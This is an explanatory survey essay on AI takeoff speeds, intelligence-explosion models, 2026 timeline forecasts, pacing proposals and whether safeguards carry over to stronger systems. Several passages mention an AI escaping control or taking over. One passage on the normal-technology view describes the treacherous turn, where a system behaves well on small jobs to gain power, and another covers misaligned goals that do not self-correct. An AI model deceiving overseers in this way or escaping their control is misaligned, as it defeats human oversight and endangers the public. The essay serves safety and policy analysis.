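The main reason to expect continued progress is the growth of effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues estimate at tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down). They warn that all three factors are uncertain, though the one for chips is perhaps the least so, and that the errors multiply. Tenfold is near the low end of published estimates, but the true rate could be significantly higher or lower. One study they cite finds that better algorithms multiply the effect of computing power by about six each year instead of three. The table shows the effect of two changes to the assumptions.

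| Assumption | Growth each year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The rounded estimate | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| Algorithms contribute a factor of 6 | 22.5 times | About 33 trillion times |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | About 3.4 million times |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about ten million after a decade, so the estimate is not a precise forecast.

It is also uncertain how much ability grows with effective compute. If each equal gain in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the one before, tenfold annual growth in effective compute yields one such gain a year, and ability rises in a straight line. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider anything between these two cases possible, and recursive improvement could in principle lead to even faster growth. They also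 accept that present methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. If AI's economic output did grow tenfold a year, the takeoff would fail Christiano's test by a wide margin, but output could easily grow much more slowly than effective compute.

Falling costs would change society even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", because present AI abilities would become a cheap commodity.

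A problem can also recur because an existing capability becomes cheaper. A search for security flaws in Linux that only a well-funded company can afford today might later be affordable for any teenager. The system would be no more capable, but a government could no longer control misuse by watching a handful of companies. Defenders could run the same search, but they would also have to install every repair before an attacker found a machine without it.

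### When problems add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, a single overwhelming event such as a superintelligence seizing control. In accumulative risk, smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. These harms include manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, all of which already exist without superintelligence.

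Familiar problems could destroy a society by happening more often, even if they get no worse. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 20 in every crisis and regains 5 a year up to its original level. If crises come every four years, it recovers completely each time. If they come every two years, it recovers only half of what it loses, and the ninth crisis uses up its last points.

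On this account, society becomes less able to cope with the individual problems, which need not return in harder form. Kasirzadeh argues that this view can reconcile people who worry about present harms with those who worry about human extinction. Both groups might be studying the same process at different points. This view also means that reviewing each AI system separately could miss the danger, because every system might pass a reasonable safety test while their combined effects kept weakening society.

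Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a related process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and formal controls such as voting and consumer choice may also weaken. This can happen without any AI plotting against people, because companies and governments replace people when AI is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind.

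The effects can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics, governments can change the rules in those companies' favour, and AI-generated news and entertainment can persuade voters to accept the result. A remedy in one area may do harm in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income, it would come to depend on them for revenue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose influence over the institutions that decide their future, and they regard such a loss as an existential catastrophe.

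People might still prevent this. They would own assets, have votes and could use AI to protect their interests, and a gradual loss of influence is easier to reverse than a military defeat. But these protections would weaken once most of the officials, journalists and lawyers people relied on were AI systems working for somebody else. The argument is largely theoretical, and its conclusion follows only if institutions stop responding to people faster than people can repair them. A slower takeoff gives people more time to make repairs, but it also gives the loss of influence time to happen. In a very fast takeoff, a decisive catastrophe would come first.

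### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, although both transformed society. Genewein and colleagues understate this view when they say it implies effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

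Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and object to treating it as something like a separate species that will determine its own future. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they explain that they mean the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and argue that controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

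On this view, the stages that matter are the steps by which any technology spreads. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into useful applications, people begin to adopt them, and organisations change how they work until the technology has diffused through the economy. These steps happen at different speeds. A laboratory might release a better language model every few months, but a hospital can't rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is legally responsible that quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformation of the economy and society to take decades.

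Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the medical-records company Epic sold to hospitals. It performed well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Experiences like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity for a different reason: replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the whole building and reorganised the work.

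Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become far more advanced. They expect people to respond by spending more of their working time specifying what AI should do, checking it and limiting what it can access. This kind of control doesn't require a person to be more intelligent than the AI. Companies already use audits, access restrictions and separate approvals to manage employees who know more than their managers.

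This leads Narayanan and Kapoor to a milder view of misalignment. They argue that nobody would give a paperclip maximizer important powers before it had proved itself on smaller jobs, where its lack of common sense would be obvious. This argument works for a system that fails openly, but it is weaker for the treacherous turn, in which a system does well on the smaller jobs in order to gain those powers.

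Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. A country might protect itself against AI-designed attacks by repairing software faster, keeping backups of essential systems and improving its public health service. These measures help regardless of which AI system is used in an attack or who uses it. They think drastic attempts to prevent superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by concentrating it in a few organisations.

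In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality, and they draw on experience with those technologies to decide what to do. They don't expect that experience to be a useful guide forever. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but not to try to predict what would come after it. They present their account as the most likely middle course but give no probability, and they say they don't know what will follow the world they describe.

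### The 2026 restatement

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots opinions about AI on two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects.

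Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and say that few others do. Some people take only the technology seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues find this view among both the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, though the two groups disagree about whether the result will be good. Other people focus only on the bottlenecks, treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want to fit AI around them.

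Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic that trials are the bottleneck, then ask whether anyone could safely shorten them, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations or reforming the regulator. In this account, bottlenecks are partly policy choices, so past delays don't show how long future ones must last.

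The restatement shares the essay's main claim that human and organisational change will set the pace. It calls AI transformative, which is consistent with the original essay's use of that word for electricity, but its tone is more urgent. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They see alignment as only one of several defences and want resilience, the most neglected of them, to become central.

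This makes their position more compatible with accumulative risk than the word "normal" might suggest. Both views focus on institutions, but Kapoor and colleagues see them as a source of stability that people can reform, while Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear that AI will remove institutions' reasons to respond to people. Whether resilience is enough depends partly on who is right, because an institution could survive every shock and still stop serving the public.

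### The laboratory as first adopter

The strongest objection to the normal-technology view is that it could be wrong about AI companies even if it is almost entirely right about hospitals, factories and courts. These institutions adopt AI slowly because they have patients, regulators, old equipment and employees who need retraining. An AI company that uses its own model for AI research has few of these problems. It invents the method, builds the application and is also the customer, so it can start using a new model the day training finishes. All the stages that take decades in the wider economy could happen inside one company within weeks.

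Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion and the speed of takeoff as separate disagreements, so slow adoption outside AI research doesn't show that superintelligence is far away. They think the most relevant warning sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that governments revise any plan based on long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. AI companies are best placed to measure this, but each has commercial reasons not to publish the results.

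In a lecture covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano presented mathematics as a warning. He said AI had produced more mathematical progress in October than the field had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. Machine-learning research is messier than mathematics and its experiments need more computing power, but it also attracts much more money and attention because automating it is a main goal of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

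Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they doubt that success in mathematics is much evidence about research in general. A proof is easier to check than whether a research question is worth asking or an experiment shows what it seems to show. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they asked the leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

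This is good evidence against the claim that AI could already replace whole research teams. It is weaker evidence about the following year because models change quickly, which is why Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly. Even without agents that can write a good paper alone, an AI company may move much faster than the rest of the economy if researchers choose the questions and AI does most of the programming and testing, at least until human judgement or computing power limits it.

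Slow adoption could even make the danger harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to give people time to adjust, whereas Yudkowsky uses it to explain why the world might look ordinary until the end. If regulators and cautious customers keep powerful AI out of daily life, most people will judge AI by the older systems they use at work. Politicians would then face little public pressure to act, even if AI inside the laboratories was improving very quickly.

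The bottlenecks would still limit what a new superintelligence could do outside the laboratory, as long as its developers controlled it. Hospitals could refuse to use it, and regulators could delay its products. But an AI that escaped would not seek approval, nor would a government that stole one. In the interview with Patel, Christiano warns that security at the leading companies is too weak to rule out theft, so a company that delayed releasing a dangerous system might lose control of it anyway.

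Even people who expect a slower transition now give real weight to a fast one. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 percent. They agreed that the gap between their estimates was too small to change the need for a serious plan.

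## How long each stage would last

A regulator could write, test and revise a rule during a five-year stage, but a five-month stage might end before the first draft was ready. Most recent estimates of how long the stages will last are based on what happens inside AI companies, because the next stage will come sooner if AI takes over the work of building AI.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

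The most detailed forecast is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages, all inside a leading AI company.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", which could replace the company's entire coding staff. To estimate when this will happen, the forecasters start from the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit organisation, measures for each new model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months. The forecasters extend this trend to the horizon they think an automated coder needs, then adjust it. Shortages of chips, money or energy could slow the trend, and AI's help with research could speed it up.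 Each doubling may also be easier than the last, because a system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling would never reach that.

In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the judgement to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research without people. Automated coding shortens this stage, but only up to a point, because even a company with unlimited programmers has a limited number of computers for experiments.

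The third stage is the intelligence explosion. As research continues, good ideas become harder to find, but the AI's research taste also improves, so the company learns more from each experiment. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even without more computers. In Bostrom's terms, optimisation power is then growing faster than recalcitrance. If ideas become harder to find faster than taste improves, the explosion stalls, and the company needs more computing power to reach superintelligence.

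The length of the final stage depends partly on how the model defines superintelligence. It requires a system's lead over the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks to be twice their lead over the median professional. That is a much lower bar than the one set by Genewein and colleagues, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts working for a decade. A short final stage in this model could therefore end well before a system meets their definition.

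In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60 percent chance within three years. The model's figures were 26 and 43 percent. Lifland raised them mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

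The dates changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing quickly with new models. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he reduced the length of task that an automated coder must reliably complete from three years of human work to one, which was a judgement about what the milestone requires rather than a measurement of progress.

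The second update of the year, also from the AI Futures Project, adds two other ways of dating the automated coder. One extends the growth of the leading company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses "coding uplift", the number of times faster that programmers work with AI. If the gain above 1 doubles every d months, the time needed to go from an uplift of u to an uplift of U is

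d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a gain (the uplift minus 1) that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The present uplift is very uncertain. METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The same calculation gives 33 months from a present uplift of 1.2 and 44 months from 1.04. The gain at 1.04 is a twenty-fifth of the gain at 2, but starting there delays the milestone by less than two years.

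All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, though they admit they may have been subconsciously biased.

The second update also makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. In the earlier version, software improvements took effect immediately, but a company may have to train a new model before it benefits from them. Brendan, a forecaster who joined for this update, went further and assumed a one-in-four chance that unknown delays would prevent any takeoff shorter than six months.

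According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about takeoff mainly because they expect research taste to improve at different speeds. Kokotajlo's median for the relevant parameter is 3 and Lifland's is 2.3. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so the stages could last longer if anyone deliberately slowed development.

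### A parameter that moves the date by 21 years

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa criticised the AI Futures Model's complexity in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

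A small change in the rate at which doublings speed up or slow down has a large effect because it compounds. Suppose an automated coder is ten doublings of the time horizon away and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the coder arrives in 40 months. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it arrives in 26 months, and if each takes 10 percent more, it arrives in 64. Kwa suspects that researchers have defined the time horizon too loosely to determine this rate precisely. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged the problem and now gives more weight to coding uplift.

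Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It follows the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f. People do the rest, and since they can all concentrate on the tasks that remain, their effective labour is multiplied by

1/(1 − f).

Automating half the tasks doubles effective labour, automating 90 percent multiplies it by 10, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. Research speeds up much less, because it also needs computing power. In Kwa's model, research output rises in proportion to effective labour raised to the power α. If α is 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only 3.2. Growth in computing power contributes more to research output than growth in labour does.

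The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032, and most reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, even though Kwa assumes that AI never automates all AI research and never develops superhuman research taste. Progress could therefore become extremely fast without a clear moment when people stopped being necessary. A government that waited for full automation before acting might wait until the most important changes were over.

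Kwa wrote the simpler model in about 15 hours and chose its parameters by educated guesswork. Because it doesn't treat research taste separately, it predicts when AI will automate research but not how soon superintelligence will follow. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is later, at 2040, but the two forecasts aren't directly comparable because automating 99 percent of AI research may be much easier than automating everything.

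### When automated research would feed on itself

Several theoretical papers from 2026 are about whether automated research would keep accelerating. They share much of their mathematics but make different assumptions about what could run short.

The simplest case starts after AI has automated all AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it using the returns to research effort, r. Better software lets the same computers do more research, but each further improvement takes more effort to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growth in AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing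 else ran short, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

The condition that nothing else runs short is hard to meet. Experiments need computing power, and the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, because researchers can learn something about large models from very small ones, but methods that work at a small scale may fail at a large one. Training time is another constraint, since the longest runs take three months or more. Developers might get around this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how far that can go.

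*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of AI progress and doesn't assume full automation. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Earlier models treated research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

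An explosion needs both. A company with a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher would still have to wait for people to do the tasks that the AI couldn't. A company whose AI could do nearly everything, but only slowly and expensively, would have too few AI researchers to cover all the tasks. Tadepalli expresses this with two rates of return,

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β),

and an explosion happens only if both are above 1. Here η measures how strongly better technology raises efficiency, and μ measures how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A higher β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. A lower λ means that researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work, and a lower σ means that progress on one task is a worse substitute for progress on another.

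The central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value could easily be on either side of the threshold. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of cases. That share rose from zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

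Tadepalli's model holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed and counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so its 49 percent figure is not a forecast. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, a need that could prevent an explosion. It also leaves out the growth in computing power that drives much of the tenfold yearly rise estimated by Genewein and colleagues. With enough new chips, progress could stay very fast even if it never became self-sustaining.

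Chan and colleagues also cite a July 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and others, which includes research on chips. It finds that automation could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate, provided that AI took over both software and hardware research quickly enough. Chan and colleagues point out that there is little evidence about which tasks will remain hard to automate.

Most of these models allow only two kinds of acceleration, one that fades and one that reaches infinity by a certain date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which showed that a minimum time per generation rules out infinite growth, also describes a path between them. Suppose capability A grows according to

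dA/dt = A log A,

with time measured in years. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. A model that rules out a mathematical singularity therefore doesn't show that people will have time to study the systems along the way.

### What researchers and laboratories report

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 AI researchers to discuss what they expected, and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other businesses and nonprofits.

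Seventeen of the 25 participants described roughly the same path. AI would first speed up human researchers, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run the whole research cycle alone. They disagreed about what would happen after that and when. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Twenty participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample can't be used to estimate how common these views are in the field, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about self-improvement and recruited others through a training programme in AI safety. The agreement on the order of events is more informative, since the sample also included critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion.

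Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models internal once they could do AI research, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. Keeping them internal would shorten the stage for everyone else. If a company used a model privately for a year before releasing it, outsiders would start learning about it when the company was already building its successors.

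In 2026, companies published much more about their own use of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported using AI in practically every part of the company. It also found that its GPT-6 model failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

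These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the company makes progress. Suppose coding takes up 30 percent of a research team's time and AI does 80 percent of it instantly. The team saves 24 percent of its time and works about 1.3 times as fast, not five times. Staff surveys are one way to measure the speed-up directly, but their results may be unreliable. In Anthropic's surveys, estimated coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first survey's respondents were selected as particularly heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two groups may not be comparable. The AI Futures Project also thinks the employees probably overestimate the benefit.

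The clearest evidence against a large speed-up came from Google DeepMind's October report, covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

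A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may describe different periods, but both could be true of the same one. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, so that a laboratory needs 30 percent more research effort each year to maintain its pace. If AI supplies the extra effort, it is essential to the gains because progress would have slowed without it, yet progress stays steady rather than accelerating. An explosion requires AI's contribution to grow faster than the difficulty of research, and neither statement shows whether that has begun.

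### Whether people can lengthen a stage

Forecasts that assume the fastest possible progress say little about what companies or governments could do to slow it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several options for the US government:

- pause all improvements to the most capable models, as a temporary measure
- require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on published safety research
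- let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research
- have independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and set a monthly limit

The nine-month rule would matter most in a fast takeoff, when a nine-month-old model would be far behind the newest one. It would make little difference if progress were slow, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it. The rule would also probably give the public access to new models before companies used them for AI research, giving outsiders more time to find faults.

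A limit on risk would target the danger more directly but would depend on the assessors' judgement. The AI Futures Project gives an example where a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover. Limiting each of three companies to an average risk of about 1 percent a month would reduce the chance of takeover to around 40 percent. That is still very high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

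### State hazard and step hazard

Lengthening a stage doesn't automatically make it safer. The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the monthly risk of having a system of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the risk, per unit of capability gained, of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. A company that stops improving its model no longer faces step hazard, but people could still steal or misuse the model, or it could escape control.

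Gan combines the two as

λ = (h + k dF/dt)e^(−S),

where λ is the total hazard at a given moment, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard and F is capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. Without new knowledge, moving slowly wouldn't reduce the total step hazard at all. A company that gains the same capability in twice the time faces half the step hazard each month, but for twice as many months. Time reduces step hazard only if people use it to learn.

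A simplified case with constant rates shows what is at stake. If h is the state hazard per month, m is the number of months and K is the total step hazard, the chance of a catastrophe during the stage is

1 − exp(−(hm + K)).

The table uses a state hazard of 0.2 percent a month. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Length of the stage | Total step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 6.0% |
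| 18 months | 5% | 8.2% |
| 18 months | 2% | 5.4% |

An extra year adds 2.4 percentage points of state hazard, so it makes the stage safer only if people learn enough to reduce the step hazard below 2.6 percent. A reduction to 2 percent would be enough. The same knowledge would probably reduce state hazard too, which strengthens the case for waiting, but state hazard could rise if thieves copied the model or criminals found new uses for it.

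The timing of a delay also matters. In Gan's main scenario, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, but half the gain in capability and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months. The AI Futures Project therefore objects that fixed limits on research computing would add most of the extra time too early, when the models are less dangerous and less able to help with safety research. It would rather slow the takeoff near the end.

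Gan finds that slowing down late can be dangerous if a rival country doesn't cooperate. In the scenario, the rival starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, fewer new ideas reach the rival, which then needs 12 months to catch up. But if the leader slows down only near the end, the rival can catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous. In Gan's calculations, both the nine-month rule and a monthly risk limit make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but make a catastrophe more likely overall. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether other countries would slow down too.

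A joint pause would avoid this problem for a while. But computing power would keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development could reach the agreed limit sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep to the agreement for almost 19 months, or nearly 32 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. The example illustrates why a pause might become harder to maintain, but its numbers depend on assumed payoffs and rates of progress, so they don't show how long a real pause would last.

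### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a much shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan also includes outside testing and government power to block risky training. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, Anthropic has already taken some steps towards the plan on its own.

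At the rates in the table, a wait of two to three months adds 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of state hazard. The wait reduces overall risk if it lowers the step hazard from 5 percent to below about 4.5 percent. Finding a single serious fault during the wait might be enough to achieve this modest reduction. The added state hazard might also be smaller, because the company could tightly restrict the new model while testing it.

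The wait could also slow a takeoff. If each generation of models normally took four months to build the next, a 90-day wait would extend this to as much as seven months, and four generations would take up to 28 months instead of 16. The actual delay would be shorter because the company could keep using its older models for research.

Ninety days would be enough to run existing tests and look for obvious misbehaviour, but probably not to discover a new kind of failure, develop a remedy and check that it works, especially if the failure appeared only after months of use. Amodei's proposal would cost companies less than the nine-month rule but give researchers much less time to learn.

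### Measurements that would narrow the range

Better data could settle some of these disagreements fairly soon. Tadepalli estimates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. A company could narrow the range by giving successive models the same tasks and recording how much computing power each needs to perform equally well. It would also have to record how much research effort went into the improvement, because fast progress that takes more and more effort may not last.

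Companies could test whether computing power would hold back automated research by running the same experiments on models of several sizes. If the methods that work best on small models are usually also best on large ones, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments. If the best method often changes with scale, they will need larger experiments, and an intelligence explosion from software alone becomes less likely.

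A company could measure how much AI speeds up its research by choosing at random which projects may use AI, then comparing how long the projects take and how good the results are. The projects would have to include choosing and interpreting experiments as well as coding, because much of the disagreement about takeoff is about research taste. Few companies would want to withhold AI from important work, but even a small trial would be more informative than asking employees how much faster they feel, which is a poor measure of speed-up.

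Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people. A rising share could show that AI is replacing researchers even if nobody announces it. They also ask whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities, and whether people can still oversee the work. OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by the perplexity of its base models, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. This would help outsiders follow one part of progress but would miss gains from the later training.

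Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. If each generation of models lasts four months, a company's yearly report could miss two generations entirely. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that governments reconsider plans based on long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

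Whether a longer stage is safer depends on how much people learn during the delay, which none of these measurements shows. Companies could find out by recording when each serious fault in a new model is discovered. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using the model to help build its successor would catch most of these faults if nearly all of them appear in the first two months, but not if many appear only after six months of use.

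## Whether safeguards carry over to stronger systems

More time with one system makes the next one safer only if the lessons from the first still apply. Supporters of the recurrence claim expect them to apply at least partly, because if a later problem has the same cause as an earlier one, a method that works on a weak model should help somewhat with a stronger one. Supporters of the novelty claim expect a method that works on weaker models to fail past some threshold, such as the point where a model does work that nobody can check.

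Both sides therefore expect safeguards to work on weak models, so success there does little to show which side is right. They disagree about what happens as the gap in ability widens. Developers can measure a safeguard's gradual decline and stop in time, but earlier measurements would give them no warning of a sudden failure.

### Why good behaviour might not spread as easily as ability

OpenAI's hope of learning from each system in a continuous series depends on each system being similar to the next. Another reason for optimism is that stronger models understand people better. A developer who wants a weak model to be honest must also teach it what honesty requires in difficult cases. A stronger model may have already learned this, so the same training could work better on it.

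*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues for pessimism on the grounds that intelligent agents tend to correct mistakes in their abilities but not in their goals. If an AI has a false belief about steel, its bridges fall down, which gives it a reason to correct the belief whatever it wants the bridges for. An AI with a slightly wrong goal gets no such signal, because a plan that achieves that goal succeeds by the AI's own standard. General intelligence is also useful for almost any task, so many kinds of training produce it, while few produce one particular set of values.

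Unlike the treacherous turn, this argument doesn't require the AI to deceive anyone. It explains why goals won't correct themselves, but developers can correct them as long as they can recognise bad behaviour. Much of the experimental work tests whether a supervisor can still recognise bad behaviour in a more capable system.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superintelligence, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used a small model from the GPT-4 family in place of the people and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

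They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher),

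where the ceiling is the score of the copy with the perfect teacher. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its teacher would recover none of it.

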